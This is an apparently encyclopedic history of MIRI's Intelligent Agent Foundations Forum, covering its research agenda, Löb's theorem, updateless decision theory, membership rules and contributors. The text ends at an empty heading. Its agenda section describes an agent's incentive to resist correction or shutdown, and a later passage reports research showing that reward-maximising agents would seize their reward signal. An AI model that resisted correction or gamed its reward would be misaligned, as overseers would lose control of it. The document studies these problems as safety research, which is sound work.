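# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and its move into the AI Alignment Forum

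## Why MIRI built a forum of its own

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website where a small group of researchers posted mathematical work, much of it unfinished, on the theory of intelligent agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built it in late 2014, opened it to outside contributors in March 2015 and ran it until 29 October 2018, when the AI Alignment Forum replaced it and took over its posts. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a person, or a hypothetical machine far more capable than either. "Agent foundations" is mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and keep its goals when it is part of the world it reasons about.

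### MIRI and its technical agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2014 its research centred on how to ensure that an intelligent machine pursues the goals its developers intended, rather than a stand-in for them. Its staff first called this problem "Friendly AI" and later "value alignment". Patrick LaVictoire, the mathematician who wrote the forum's public welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), described the aim as finding foundations that would still hold for a machine better than its developers at creative problem-solving and able to modify itself or build successors.

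MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein turned this aim into a technical agenda at the end of 2014. In its introduction, which appears in the Effective Altruism Forum notice *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they argued that a reliable, error-tolerant design does good only if its goals match human interests, and that theoretical work already possible would make such designs easier to find later.

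LaVictoire's post listed six topics from the agenda. The first was decision theory, where the standard theories lead an agent to choose badly when other agents can predict its choices. Logical uncertainty concerned how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that it has not yet worked out, such as whether a very long number is prime. "Reflective world-models" covered the problem that an agent's hardware is part of the environment it is modelling, while some theories of ideal learning leave the agent unable to represent the true hypothesis about itself. A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by its developers. Corrigibility is hard to secure because an agent will usually do worse by its present goal if someone changes that goal, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. Self-trust, or "Vingean reflection" (after the novelist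 Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a smarter mind will do), concerned how an agent that rewrites itself can have grounds for trusting the result. Value learning was on the list because nobody has managed to specify human values, and people may need the machine's help to do it.

Most of this work idealises heavily. Fallenstein defended this in an early post on the forum, *Topological truth predicates* (2014), arguing that a model with unlimited computing power lets researchers set aside complications irrelevant to the problem and see which features of reality cause which difficulties. The post's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans perfectly but that no computer could run. AIXI has to know everything that happens in each world it considers possible, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI.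 Extra computing power does not help, because the problem is self-reference.

When the forum opened, one critic on the group blog LessWrong argued that the first superintelligent machines would be patchworks of special-purpose techniques, and that proofs about idealised reasoners would have little bearing on them. A researcher then working for MIRI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic problem before making some progress on the easier one. This reply is convincing for obstacles that remain even with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI's, but less so for solutions that depend on unlimited computing power, since they may have no workable approximation.

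### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 appears throughout the forum's results. On the day the forum opened to the public, MIRI (2015) released a report by LaVictoire, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, to explain why so many of MIRI's papers relied on the theorem.

The setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for proving statements about whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so PA can also prove statements about what a program will do, and about what PA itself can prove. Write □C for "PA proves C". One would expect PA to vouch for its own proofs, that is, to prove □C → C ("if PA proves C, then C is true") for any sentence C whatever. Löb showed that it cannot, unless PA is inconsistent:

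If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C.

So PA can prove "if PA proves C, then C" only when it can already prove C. To derive this, suppose PA proves □C → C. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → C, or "if PA proves L, then C". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose, reasoning inside PA, that □L holds. Since L is equivalent to □L → C, PA also proves □L → C.
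2. Whenever PA proves a sentence, it can prove that it does so, which gives □□L. Putting this together with step 1 gives □C.
3. PA has now established □L → □C. With the starting assumption □C → C, it follows that □L → C.
4. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. It therefore proves □L as well, and from □L and □L → C it concludes C.

If C is "0 = 1", then □C → C means "PA does not prove that 0 = 1", which is to say that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

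For MIRI, Löb's theorem was first of all an obstacle. Suppose an agent that acts only on what it can prove in PA is deciding whether to hand over to a more capable successor that also reasons in PA. The agent would like to rely on the general rule that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Formally, the rule is □C → C for every sentence C saying that an action is safe, but PA proves this only for the sentences it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's conclusions itself, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then every handover loses some proving power. LaVictoire's welcome post mentioned a way round the obstacle, but that approach lets each version of the agent leave an action to the next, so the action can be put off indefinitely.

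The same theorem can also help agents to cooperate. Let two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program can read the other's source code, and each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that the other will cooperate. At first sight neither has anything to start from. Now let C be "both programs cooperate". If PA proves C, each program finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so each cooperates, and C is true. PA can follow that reasoning, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem it proves C, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. (Real programs have to give up at some length of proof, but a bounded form of the theorem gives the same result if the limit is generous enough.)

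### Updateless decision theory

The forum's other recurring idea is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then picks the best act. Under UDT, the agent picks a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best from the standpoint of having observed nothing, then carries out the part that applies.

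Suppose that a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates on the coin sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. An agent following UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

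Many people object to this because, by the time the predictor asks, the agent can no longer win the $10,000. The best reply from UDT's defenders is that an agent that knew about the game before the toss, and could rewrite its own code, would rewrite itself to pay. A decision theory that its own followers would abandon at the first opportunity is a poor foundation for machines that can alter themselves, which were MIRI's main concern. The reply is weaker for an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed, because it would never have wanted to make the change.

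In symbols, UDT selects the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability of w before any observation, and U(w, π) measures how well w turns out if the agent follows π. The hard part is U(w, π). If the agent is a deterministic program, it will in fact follow one policy only, and it is unclear what "how well things would turn out" means for all the others. The forum's contributors went at this with proofs. Their agents look for theorems of the form "if this program takes action a, the outcome is u", and since those are theorems about the very program that is doing the proving, Löb's theorem governs what the agents can and cannot find.

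### From an email group to a website

Before 2014, this work took place in a closed email group on decision theory and on LessWrong, a public blog about human rationality that Yudkowsky had helped to start. According to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of the forum's early users came from the email group or had written on LessWrong, and MIRI wanted a place for focused mathematical collaboration that newcomers could still find and join.

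LessWrong was open, but it mixed technical work with unrelated posts, as the archive on GreaterWrong (2014), an alternative interface to the site, shows. On 27 October 2014 Stuart Armstrong posted a technical piece on UDT and selfishness. It appeared between a request for reading on vaccination and a thread for "stupid questions". That week's posts also included a monthly bragging thread and notices of meetups in several countries. Armstrong's piece still drew 52 comments, so the mixture had not driven readers away from technical work.

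About a week later Fallenstein, under the username Benya_Fallenstein, published a post called "Welcome!" on a site that did not yet have a name. LessWrong had hosted some discussion of these topics, Fallenstein wrote, but Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic there. The new site would also let MIRI share results sooner with readers who already knew the background. Several results remained unpublished because a self-contained report would have needed a great deal of motivation and context, even though the mathematics was not especially hard to write up. Anyone could read the site, but only invited people could write on it. Fallenstein thanked Vladimir Slepnev for the initial impetus and Elliott Jin for helping make it happen.

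The post promised four pieces of work within two weeks:

- a formalism in which perfect reasoners can reason about a world that contains other perfect reasoners;
- a formal model of utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal for an agent that gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to its goals, together with a new variant of it;
- a proof that a version of UDT based on proof search is, in a certain sense, optimal;
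- an idea for machines that predict the future without any incentive to manipulate the people who consult them.

GreaterWrong dates "Welcome!" to 3:20 a.m. on 4 November 2014, which may still have been the evening of 3 November in California. This fits the 15 November date of *Topological truth predicates*, which delivers the first part of the formalism for perfect reasoners and appeared within the two weeks Fallenstein had allowed.

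A reply to that post shows how useful work could go unseen in closed channels. Paul Christiano, another early contributor, wrote that he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed a construction with a similar result in March 2013, in terms more familiar to computer scientists, and that he and Jessica Taylor had worked it out that April after a MIRI workshop. He half remembered it when he saw Fallenstein's post, then found it in his email. A result of direct use to a MIRI researcher had stayed there for a year and a half. This is a single case, but a public forum is a sensible remedy for it. The drawback was a smaller audience. Fallenstein's post drew six comments, including one from Christiano and two replies from Fallenstein, compared with 52 for Armstrong's. Some of the difference surely comes from the mathematics, which requires set theory and topology. An early commenter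 on "Welcome!" had expected this and urged contributors not to lose heart if nobody seemed to be reading, since mathematical proposals take longer to write and to digest.

In "Welcome!", Fallenstein invited readers to suggest a name for the site, and by its public launch in March 2015 it was called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The name describes the mathematics but not the moral aim. Fallenstein had used the term "Friendly AI" freely in November 2014, but LaVictoire did not use it in the March 2015 welcome post and called the problem value alignment.

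### The launch in March 2015

In its launch notice, MIRI described the forum as "privately active for several months". "Privately" was slightly imprecise, since Fallenstein had described the site as readable by everyone from the start, but until March only invited members could write there. The notice pointed readers to eight posts by six authors, including Fallenstein's on utility indifference and on predictors that do not manipulate, both promised in November, and one by Soares on why an agent cannot work out an action's consequences simply by conditioning on taking that action.

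LaVictoire gave a blunter account of the move when he announced the forum on LessWrong. MIRI had been sending academic researchers there to read about decision theory, and they came away wondering why the site also discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. He did not say how many reacted this way or whether any lost interest as a result. But MIRI had good reason to care about first impressions, because it was trying to interest university mathematicians in problems that already sounded strange.

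One objection is that a technical section within LessWrong would have been enough. It would have kept the research posts together and spared MIRI the burden of building and maintaining software. LaVictoire admitted that developer time was a bottleneck, and at the launch people could log in only through Facebook. But a section would have done less about the embarrassment LaVictoire described, because a visiting professor would still have been one click away from the discussions of cryonics. The objection looks stronger in hindsight, since the forum's successor in 2018 shared LessWrong's software and accounts, under a separate name and address.

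Three contributors wrote digests of the work so far to help newcomers catch up, and MIRI's *April 2015 newsletter* (2015) recommended the digests. Taylor covered reflective oracles, the idealised devices that grew out of the exchange between Fallenstein and Christiano. Fallenstein covered corrigibility and utility indifference, and LaVictoire covered UDT and the logic of provability.

The records give different dates for the launch. MIRI's notice that the forum was launching "today" is dated 18 March 2015. GreaterWrong (2015) lists LaVictoire's announcement on LessWrong at 00:35 UTC on 20 March, which was the afternoon of 19 March in California. The EA Forum wiki (2020) dates his welcome post to 23 March, and GreaterWrong gives the same date, with a time of 21:53 UTC. But MIRI's notice of 18 March already quotes the welcome post, so the post must have first appeared before 23 March unless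 MIRI edited the notice later.

The most likely explanation is that some dates on the forum's old posts are too late. GreaterWrong dates Fallenstein's digest on corrigibility 24 March, but LaVictoire linked to it in a note dated 22 March. The welcome post's date of 23 March may be the date of a revision, since LaVictoire reworded its list of unsuitable subjects after readers on LessWrong complained, and the surviving version has the new wording. The launch should be dated 18 March.

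## How the forum admitted people and decided what was on topic

A few veterans of the email group that the forum replaced wrote its posts for about the first four months, as invited members. Each could publish posts, comment, and "Like" what other members wrote. In *Welcome!*, Fallenstein hoped that people outside MIRI would join in too, but warned that non-members would probably have to wait until early 2015 at the earliest, because there were only some ideas so far about how to review their submissions.

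A few days before the public launch, the administrators shared a draft of the new rules with the existing members. They wanted a conversation that everybody could watch and newcomers could gradually join, and they thought this would require serious moderation. Under the draft, members would decide which outside contributions the public saw, and the administrators would decide who became a member.

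### From outsider to member

Suppose that in spring 2015 a logic graduate student found a case where two proof-searching programs fail to cooperate and wanted the forum's members to look at it. She would have gone through the following steps.

1. She writes up the result somewhere else, such as her own blog or the publishing site Medium, because an outsider cannot publish an article on the forum itself.
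2. She logs in with a Facebook account and submits a link to the write-up, with a title.
3. The link appears on the forum, but only she and the members can see it.
4. One member Likes it. Members can now reply to her, though the public still sees nothing.
5. Another member Likes it, and the link becomes visible to everyone.
6. She does the same with more of her own work. After a few good links the administrators invite her to become a full member, and from then on she can post, comment and Like without waiting for anyone's approval.

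The administrators did not define "a few" or "good", and they expected the details to change as the community grew. They also hoped to let members recommend people for membership, which the software did not yet allow. A contributor did not strictly need Likes to be invited, because the invitation depended on what the administrators thought of her work. But they had little reason to consider a link that no member had Liked.

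The system was most likely to stall while she waited for Likes. Imagine that each active member has a one-in-ten chance of reading her link and Liking it, independently of the others. With n active members, the chance that she gets at least two Likes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

If each active member independently has a one-in-ten chance of Liking a contribution, the chance that it gets at least two Likes is 92% with forty active members, 26% with ten, and 8% with five. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and real members would not act independently, but a threshold that hardly matters on a busy site can still stop most contributions on a quiet one. Letting members reply after a single Like helped a good deal, since the chance of at least one Like with ten active members is 65%.

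An author whose link received no Likes also could not tell whether members had read her proof and thought it poor or had never opened it. This was made worse because mathematics is slow to read, and newer posts could arrive before anyone had formed a view.

Soon after the launch, one outsider reported on LessWrong that his link had become public after getting two Likes, but that his reply to a comment on it had not, at least for readers who were not logged in. Under the rules, each comment by a non-member needed two Likes of its own. He suggested that once a link was public, its author's replies to comments on it should be public too, and he worried that hiding newcomers' comments by default would discourage them. He was told that the change to replies sounded like a good feature request.

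The system can reasonably be defended. The student's write-up was already public on her own site, so the forum limited the demands on its members' attention without restricting her freedom to publish. A small group of researchers doing difficult mathematics has good reason to do that. Still, the people who built the forum's successor thought the old site had made entry too hard. In July 2018 Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that some aspects of the old site's design had made it difficult to maintain and had made it harder to bring in new researchers.

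### MathOverflow, Hacker News and Facebook

The administrators modeled the forum on two much larger sites. They took its tiers of membership from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians where users gain privileges as other users vote for their contributions. Two of MathOverflow's founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, advised the administrators, who credited them with many of the ideas in the draft. The administrators took the idea of submitting a bare link with a title from Hacker News, a site for programmers run by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

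The forum was stricter than MathOverflow and Hacker News, the two sites it was modeled on, because newcomers needed votes to be seen at all. On MathOverflow, a newcomer's question is public immediately, and votes determine what else the newcomer may do. On Hacker News, anyone can see a link on the page of new submissions before it has any votes. Both sites also had thousands of readers to vote.

One reader urged the organisers to explain their reasons whenever they did something differently from MathOverflow, the leading site in the field. The answer was that several people had already raised MathOverflow's example, but that the forum's purpose differed in a number of ways. One relevant difference seems to be that a good MathOverflow question usually has an answer a specialist can check, while much of the forum's work consisted of proposing new definitions, which take longer to judge. This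 difference supports relying on expert voters, but it does little to justify hiding a contribution until they have voted.

The forum launched with only a Facebook login because logging in through Facebook or Google is one of the easier ways to keep out automated spam, and the developers had not yet built the Google version. A commenter from Oxford objected almost immediately. The commenter had no Facebook account, and neither did many productive people there, including "Nick and Anders", presumably Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. If so, Bostrom could not log in, although he could have had a membership if he had asked. LaVictoire recommended his book *Superintelligence* in *Welcome, new contributors!* to readers who wanted to know why the research mattered. The organisers agreed that a Google login was a high priority.

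### The software

Fallenstein called the site minimal and a little rough around the edges in November, and LaVictoire repeated the description in March. But it supported LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas, which was the feature mathematicians most wanted. The first person to reply to Fallenstein's announcement began by expressing delight at this.

Contributors wrote in Pandoc markdown, a plain-text notation in which simple marks stand for headings, links and emphasis. A user who asked which HTML tags the site accepted was told to click "formatting help" beside the text box and then follow a link at the bottom of the page that opened. The forum also supported LaTeX, but outsiders benefited less from it than members did because they had to host their articles on another site. Medium, which was suggested as a host, had no built-in way to typeset proofs.

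Readers could follow the forum through an RSS feed, and one reader built a second feed that left out the comments. Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin worked on the forum's code, and both welcome posts invited readers to help improve it on GitHub. Searches today do not turn up the repository. They also turn up no later announcement of a change to the admission rules, so it is unclear whether members were ever allowed to recommend newcomers, or whether the two-Like threshold lasted until the forum closed.

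### Three grades of topic

The draft rules sorted subjects into three grades.

- **Definitely on topic:** the six subjects of MIRI's research agenda, from decision theory to value learning.
- **Generally on topic:** mathematical groundwork for agents that modify themselves, abstract properties of systems of goals, and workable theoretical or computational models of the subjects on the agenda.
- **Not generally on topic, unless specifically connected to a relevant subject:** recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning, existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future), effective altruism, human rationality, mathematical logic and philosophy of mind.

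Discussion of the forum itself would usually be off topic as well. The administrators asked members not to encourage off-topic discussions and planned to add a button for reporting them.

The administrators' exclusions included existential risk and mathematical logic as topics in their own right. These seem odd for a site meant to make advanced AI safe, because existential risk was why many of its writers cared about the subject and mathematical logic was their main tool. A supporter of effective altruism asked on LessWrong where to put questions about MIRI's work now, and whether MIRI's staff had left LessWrong for good. The reply was that LessWrong remained a great place for those conversations, and that the new forum was not expected to draw people away from it.

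LaVictoire's list of off-topic subjects at the launch dropped the draft's exception for work connected to a relevant subject. It also added a final item, anything that "cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". Moderators could close discussion of anything on the list. Readers on LessWrong objected to both changes within days.

### What counts as formal enough

One reader pointed out that the new item, by banning whatever nobody had yet formalised, could rule out a necessary stage of research. Before anyone can write down a definition of corrigibility, for example, people have to work through informal examples and try to isolate the principle behind them. The same reader feared "cargo cult formalization", in which a writer puts a vague idea into symbols to get it past the moderators without making it any clearer.

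Another reader proposed exempting discussion of how to formalise a subject, and suggested that LaVictoire instead prohibit what he actually disliked, non-technical philosophising. Otherwise the rule would also exclude projects such as OpenCog, which tried to build general AI from several components and had no single mathematical model. Even experimental results from a running system would be off topic.

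LaVictoire agreed that he had wanted to encourage half-formalised work and asked for better wording. The surviving version replaces the clause about formalisation with "non-technical philosophizing". It also changes "recent advances" in AI to "general advances", adds "general futurism" to the list of off-topic subjects, and restores the exception for subjects "directly applied to a more relevant area". Anything directly connected to MIRI's research mission was now on topic.

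The critics of the clause were right. Armstrong's utility indifference, one of the forum's own subjects, began as a proposal and only later got the formal model that Fallenstein promised in November 2014. Under the original wording, a moderator could have closed a discussion of the proposal just when it needed a mathematician's attention.

### Whether machine learning belonged

The new wording did not settle the argument about machine learning. One reader had warned that the exclusion would put off AI researchers sympathetic to safety, and suggested excluding only advances with no connection to formal safety measures. A harsher critic, the one already mentioned who thought real AI would be a patchwork of techniques, told the organisers to enjoy their ivory tower. The forum's side replied that there were plenty of places to discuss the latest techniques, and that this one was for groundwork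 that would hold up against machines smarter than people. The critic answered that it was a mistake to treat those as separate subjects, and that there was nowhere to discuss practical work on AI safety.

The exclusion was narrower in practice than it sounded. The researcher who took up the critic's arguments, then at MIRI, said that a post giving reasons why deep learning can or can't learn human values would definitely be on topic, but a report of how well deep learning does on standard tests would not. MIRI's launch notice, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), listed LaVictoire's post "Modeling goal stability in machine learning" among the work already on the site.

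Outsiders had to judge the forum by its wording and front page, and some concluded that it was not for them. In *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, a discussion from late in the forum's life, one researcher said he had never posted or linked anything there because he assumed the site was for work consisting of "pages of equations", which he could not yet produce. That assumption, rather than the Likes or the Facebook login, kept him from trying.

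The critic's best example was a recommendation system somewhere inside Google or Facebook that the critic said was showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The critic argued that learning to keep even a simple system within its creators' values would help people immediately and teach researchers something about the larger problem. The MIRI researcher agreed that a small-scale demonstration of value learning would be on topic. It might, for example, show the strengths and weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. On this example, the two sides disagreed more about what researchers should do first than about what the rules allowed.

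### Theory first, or theory and practice together

The critic thought that time spent on AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, was probably wasted, because no real machine would contain anything like Solomonoff induction. This method, which is at the core of AIXI, makes predictions by weighing every computable explanation of the data and favouring the simpler ones. The MIRI researcher replied that researchers would first design a safe agent that relies on Solomonoff induction, then ask whether a practical method such as deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. The researcher compared this to ordinary programming, where one can specify what a component must do without specifying how.

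This works only if the design stays safe despite small errors in prediction. A proof that assumes perfect prediction may establish nothing about an agent that is right 99% of the time, particularly if its rare mistakes fall in the cases that matter most. The researcher conceded part of this, saying that the need to scale a theory down makes problems such as logical uncertainty much harder. There was some evidence that scaling down was possible, since programmers had derived working algorithms from AIXI, one of which had learned to play Pac-Man. The critic replied that this algorithm would not scale to problems of real-world complexity, for reasons given in the paper on it.

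A different commenter had better evidence for studying ideal agents. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed several kinds of AIXI-like agent and showed that some of them would take control of their own inputs. An agent built to maximise a reward signal gets the most reward by seizing the signal, if it can, rather than by doing the work the signal was supposed to measure. The commenter compared this to laboratory rats that press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and stop eating. Ring and Orseau also found kinds of agent that would not do this. Their argument requires an agent that maximises reward and can interfere with the signal. Neither condition requires unlimited computing power, so the fault they found in an idealised model could also appear in real designs.

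The two sides also argued from history. The critic claimed that theory and practice nearly always advance together, and that theorists more often explain what engineers have already built. The MIRI researcher cited Alan Turing as a counterexample, since he worked out the basics of computer science before sufficiently general computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computing machine nearly a century before Turing, and that business-equipment companies had been selling special-purpose machines for decades. Turing, the critic argued, was therefore explaining devices already known to work. Another commenter added that Babbage's aims were practical, and that Konrad Zuse, who built the first working computer, may not have known of Turing's work.

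The critic overstated the case, because Babbage never finished his machine. When Turing published his theory in 1936, calculators worked but nobody had run a general-purpose computer. On the other hand, if Zuse managed without the theory, engineers did not need it to get started. They mainly learned from Turing's paper that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will do, which nobody could have learned by building more machines. The example therefore supports searching for obstacles that every design must face much better than it supports searching for a working design.

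Turing's example also leaves out what worried MIRI most. A computer that gives wrong answers can be repaired, but a safety method might work on every weak system and then fail on a powerful one. The researcher's example was a machine that must make a pivotal decision of a kind missing from its training data. This is a good reason to distrust purely practical work, but not to trust purely theoretical work more, since theorists who never test their ideas on a running system can pursue a mistaken idea for a long time before they find out.

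Much of the disagreement depended on how soon general AI would arrive. The critic expected the first one 10 to 15 years from March 2015, between 2025 and 2030, and argued that a theory-first approach is useless until it is nearly complete. Another commenter put the median date close to 2070 and said that MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, held roughly the same view. The MIRI researcher thought the critic's dates fairly unlikely but agreed that half-finished solutions might be worth having in case those dates proved right, and admitted to not knowing a good way to make them. This was a serious gap, because the forum's rules gave most of its space to research that would be useful only if there were decades to finish it.

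For the shorter timescale, the critic proposed that MIRI go back to the problem of confining an untrusted machine, by devising physical limits, incentives and tests of how dangerous it is. The critic also wanted MIRI to use powerful AI as a tool for human thinkers instead of building an agent with its own goals. One commenter objected that a tool can also produce a disastrous plan that people then carry out. The MIRI researcher thought the confinement work was probably useful, and pointed out that Stuart Armstrong was already doing some of it on the forum.

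## Who wrote on the forum and how they used it

Two people wrote most of the forum's early posts. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, worked on nearly every subject on its agenda, including decision theory, corrigibility and agents that can model one another. Stuart Armstrong, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, concentrated on control, looking for ways to build an agent that doesn't manipulate its operators, accepts changes to its goals, or has little effect on anything outside its task.

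Three other early authors worked for MIRI. Nate Soares, its executive director by the time of MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), wrote about decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire wrote about whether machine-learning systems would keep their goals. Jessica Taylor, who earned her degrees in computer science at Stanford, wrote about reflective oracles and decision theory. She was probably the MIRI researcher who answered the forum's critics on LessWrong in the discussion of *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), since that person was doing a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, surveyed eight areas of research on keeping learning systems in line with their operators' interests. So by then some of MIRI's staff were studying learning systems, which the critics had accused them of ignoring.

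Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in learning theory (the mathematics of what a program can infer from data), was the most influential early contributor from outside MIRI's staff. According to Filan (2021), he finished his PhD in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, though MIRI was already calling him an OpenAI researcher in February 2017. Vladimir Slepnev, who had first encouraged Fallenstein to build the site, wrote about decision theory, as did Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later a co-author of MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction.

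Other writers became prominent after the public launch. Scott Garrabrant was the lead author of the logical induction paper. Vanessa Kosoy tried to rebuild much of the agenda on learning theory, and Alex Appel later worked with her. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who both later worked at MIRI, wrote about logical uncertainty and decision theory.

### How much they wrote

No published tally seems to cover the forum's full history, so the best figures come from lists that its members made in March 2015. MIRI named eight posts in its launch notice. Fallenstein's *Forum Digest* (2015) on corrigibility and related ideas listed 15, and Taylor's *Forum Digest* (2015) on reflective oracles, which she signed "jessicata", listed seven. Two posts appear on both MIRI's list and Fallenstein's, so the three lists include 28 different posts.

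| Author | Posts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 12 | Control |
| Benja Fallenstein | 9 | Reflective oracles, control, decision theory |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 1 | Decision theory |
| Paul Christiano | 1 | Self-improving agents |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 1 | Goal stability in machine learning |
| Vladimir Slepnev | 1 | Decision theory |
| Nate Soares | 1 | Decision theory |
| Nisan Stiennon | 1 | Reflective oracles |
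| Jessica Taylor | 1 | Reflective oracles, decision theory |

Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Taylor, the four who worked for MIRI, together wrote 12 of the 28 posts, and Armstrong alone wrote another 12.

This sample probably understates MIRI's share because it leaves out most of the early posts on decision theory. Fallenstein's author page on the AI Alignment Forum lists five more of these posts from before the launch. Adding them raises MIRI's share to 17 of 33, or 52%, but this overcorrects because it adds no decision theory posts by anyone else. About half is a reasonable estimate for the private months. The 33 posts also mean that the forum averaged at least one or two posts a week between early November 2014 and late March 2015.

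The lists stop just as outsiders began to arrive, so they can't show how output changed from 2015 to 2018. Fallenstein, at least, seems to have stopped posting almost immediately. The newest post on the author page is the March 2015 digest, though some comments there are later. Near the end of the forum's life, the person who started the discussion *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong* thought that many or even most researchers had begun posting on LessWrong instead. The same person had hoped the forum would eventually attract everyone working on alignment, not only the "MIRI-sphere".

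Discussion was thin. Fallenstein's ten latest posts have 20 comments in total, with no more than four on any post and none on two of them. The total may include comments added after the forum closed, and it leaves out conversations between authors by email, in the office or at workshops. It also covers only one author, and a post on a less technical question could get many more comments.

### Unfinished notes and corrections

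Many posts were more like notebook entries than papers. In one, Fallenstein discussed a result about a problem with combining two goals, one for normal operation and one for shutting down. The result covered only weighted sums of the two, and Fallenstein asked whether another way of combining them would avoid the problem, but concluded that the question wasn't quite well-formed. A journal probably wouldn't have published that, but it could save another researcher a week of work. Another contributor put "Very Early Draft" in the title of a proposal. In reply, Fallenstein raised the most important question for the proposal, whether an agent that proved an action would reach its goal could ever be sure of actually reaching it.

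Fallenstein did a good deal of this checking. One post estimated the length of the proof PA would need to show what a program does. Fallenstein answered that the obvious proof is longer, because it has to include the contents of the program's memory after every step. After t steps the memory can hold about t symbols, so the proof takes on the order of t² symbols. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps, that is roughly a million symbols rather than a few thousand. Fallenstein called the point unimportant, and for that argument it was, since the proof's length still seemed to grow only as a power of t.

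A more serious gap was in another contributor's argument about an agent that follows the "chicken rule". If such an agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. The contributor had argued that if PA is consistent, it can't prove that the agent won't take action 1. Fallenstein thought the argument needed PA to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take action 1, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false, which a consistent system can do.

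Fallenstein then edited the reply to add a decision problem from an earlier post, for which the contributor's argument did seem to work. Like LaVictoire, Fallenstein encouraged the contributor to write the idea up as a separate post.

Fallenstein's advice to another author shows why such corrections were possible. The author had described what certain agents would do without defining all the terms, so readers could argue about the claim but couldn't prove or refute it. Fallenstein accepted this as a reasonable stage of research but recommended small models with fully specified mathematics, because other people can then point out when a result isn't true as stated.

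### From first post to paper

One longer line of research, on reflective oracles, began with Fallenstein's post of November 2014 and Christiano's reply to it. In the post, agents predicted each other using a device that answered questions about logical sentences. Christiano suggested that the device should answer questions about programs instead. Fallenstein did this in a second post, with the drawback that the device had to answer "no" whenever it was asked about a program that might never finish.

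A third post used the device to define an ideal method of prediction, but the definition needed some awkward precautions. In the fourth, Fallenstein made the definition much simpler by changing how the device treated programs that don't finish and letting it handle programs that print a stream of digits. The fifth post showed that the extension to streams wasn't needed, because an agent could get the same information from the simpler device by asking about one digit at a time, given the digits before it.

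Fallenstein and Taylor wrote up the theory as a paper with Christiano, whose comment had redirected the work. Taylor wrote in her digest that readers who only wanted the current state of the research could just read the papers, and that the posts showed how it had developed. She kept returning to the subject, and in 2025 *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* announced joint work with her, Marcus Hutter and Jan Leike.

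Without the digests, a newcomer who read these five posts in order would have learned two versions of the theory that Fallenstein had already abandoned. Each digest summarized every post in a sentence or two and grouped related posts. The digests also gave authors a chance to object. A reader who was evidently Armstrong replied to Fallenstein's digest that later ideas had probably overtaken some of the older ones, and that one of his proposals was under the wrong heading. Fallenstein moved it. On the author page, the digest has a score of 17 and the nine other posts have between one and four, though people could still vote after the forum closed. A later reader found almost all of the digest's links dead, which made it much less useful.

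Christiano developed his ideas mainly outside the forum, in essays on his blog about AI control. Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, argued with him both there and on the forum. MIRI's newsletter directed readers to new forum posts. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), a copy of that month's issue, lists two, one of which presented an open problem for readers to try.

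### The dispute with Christiano

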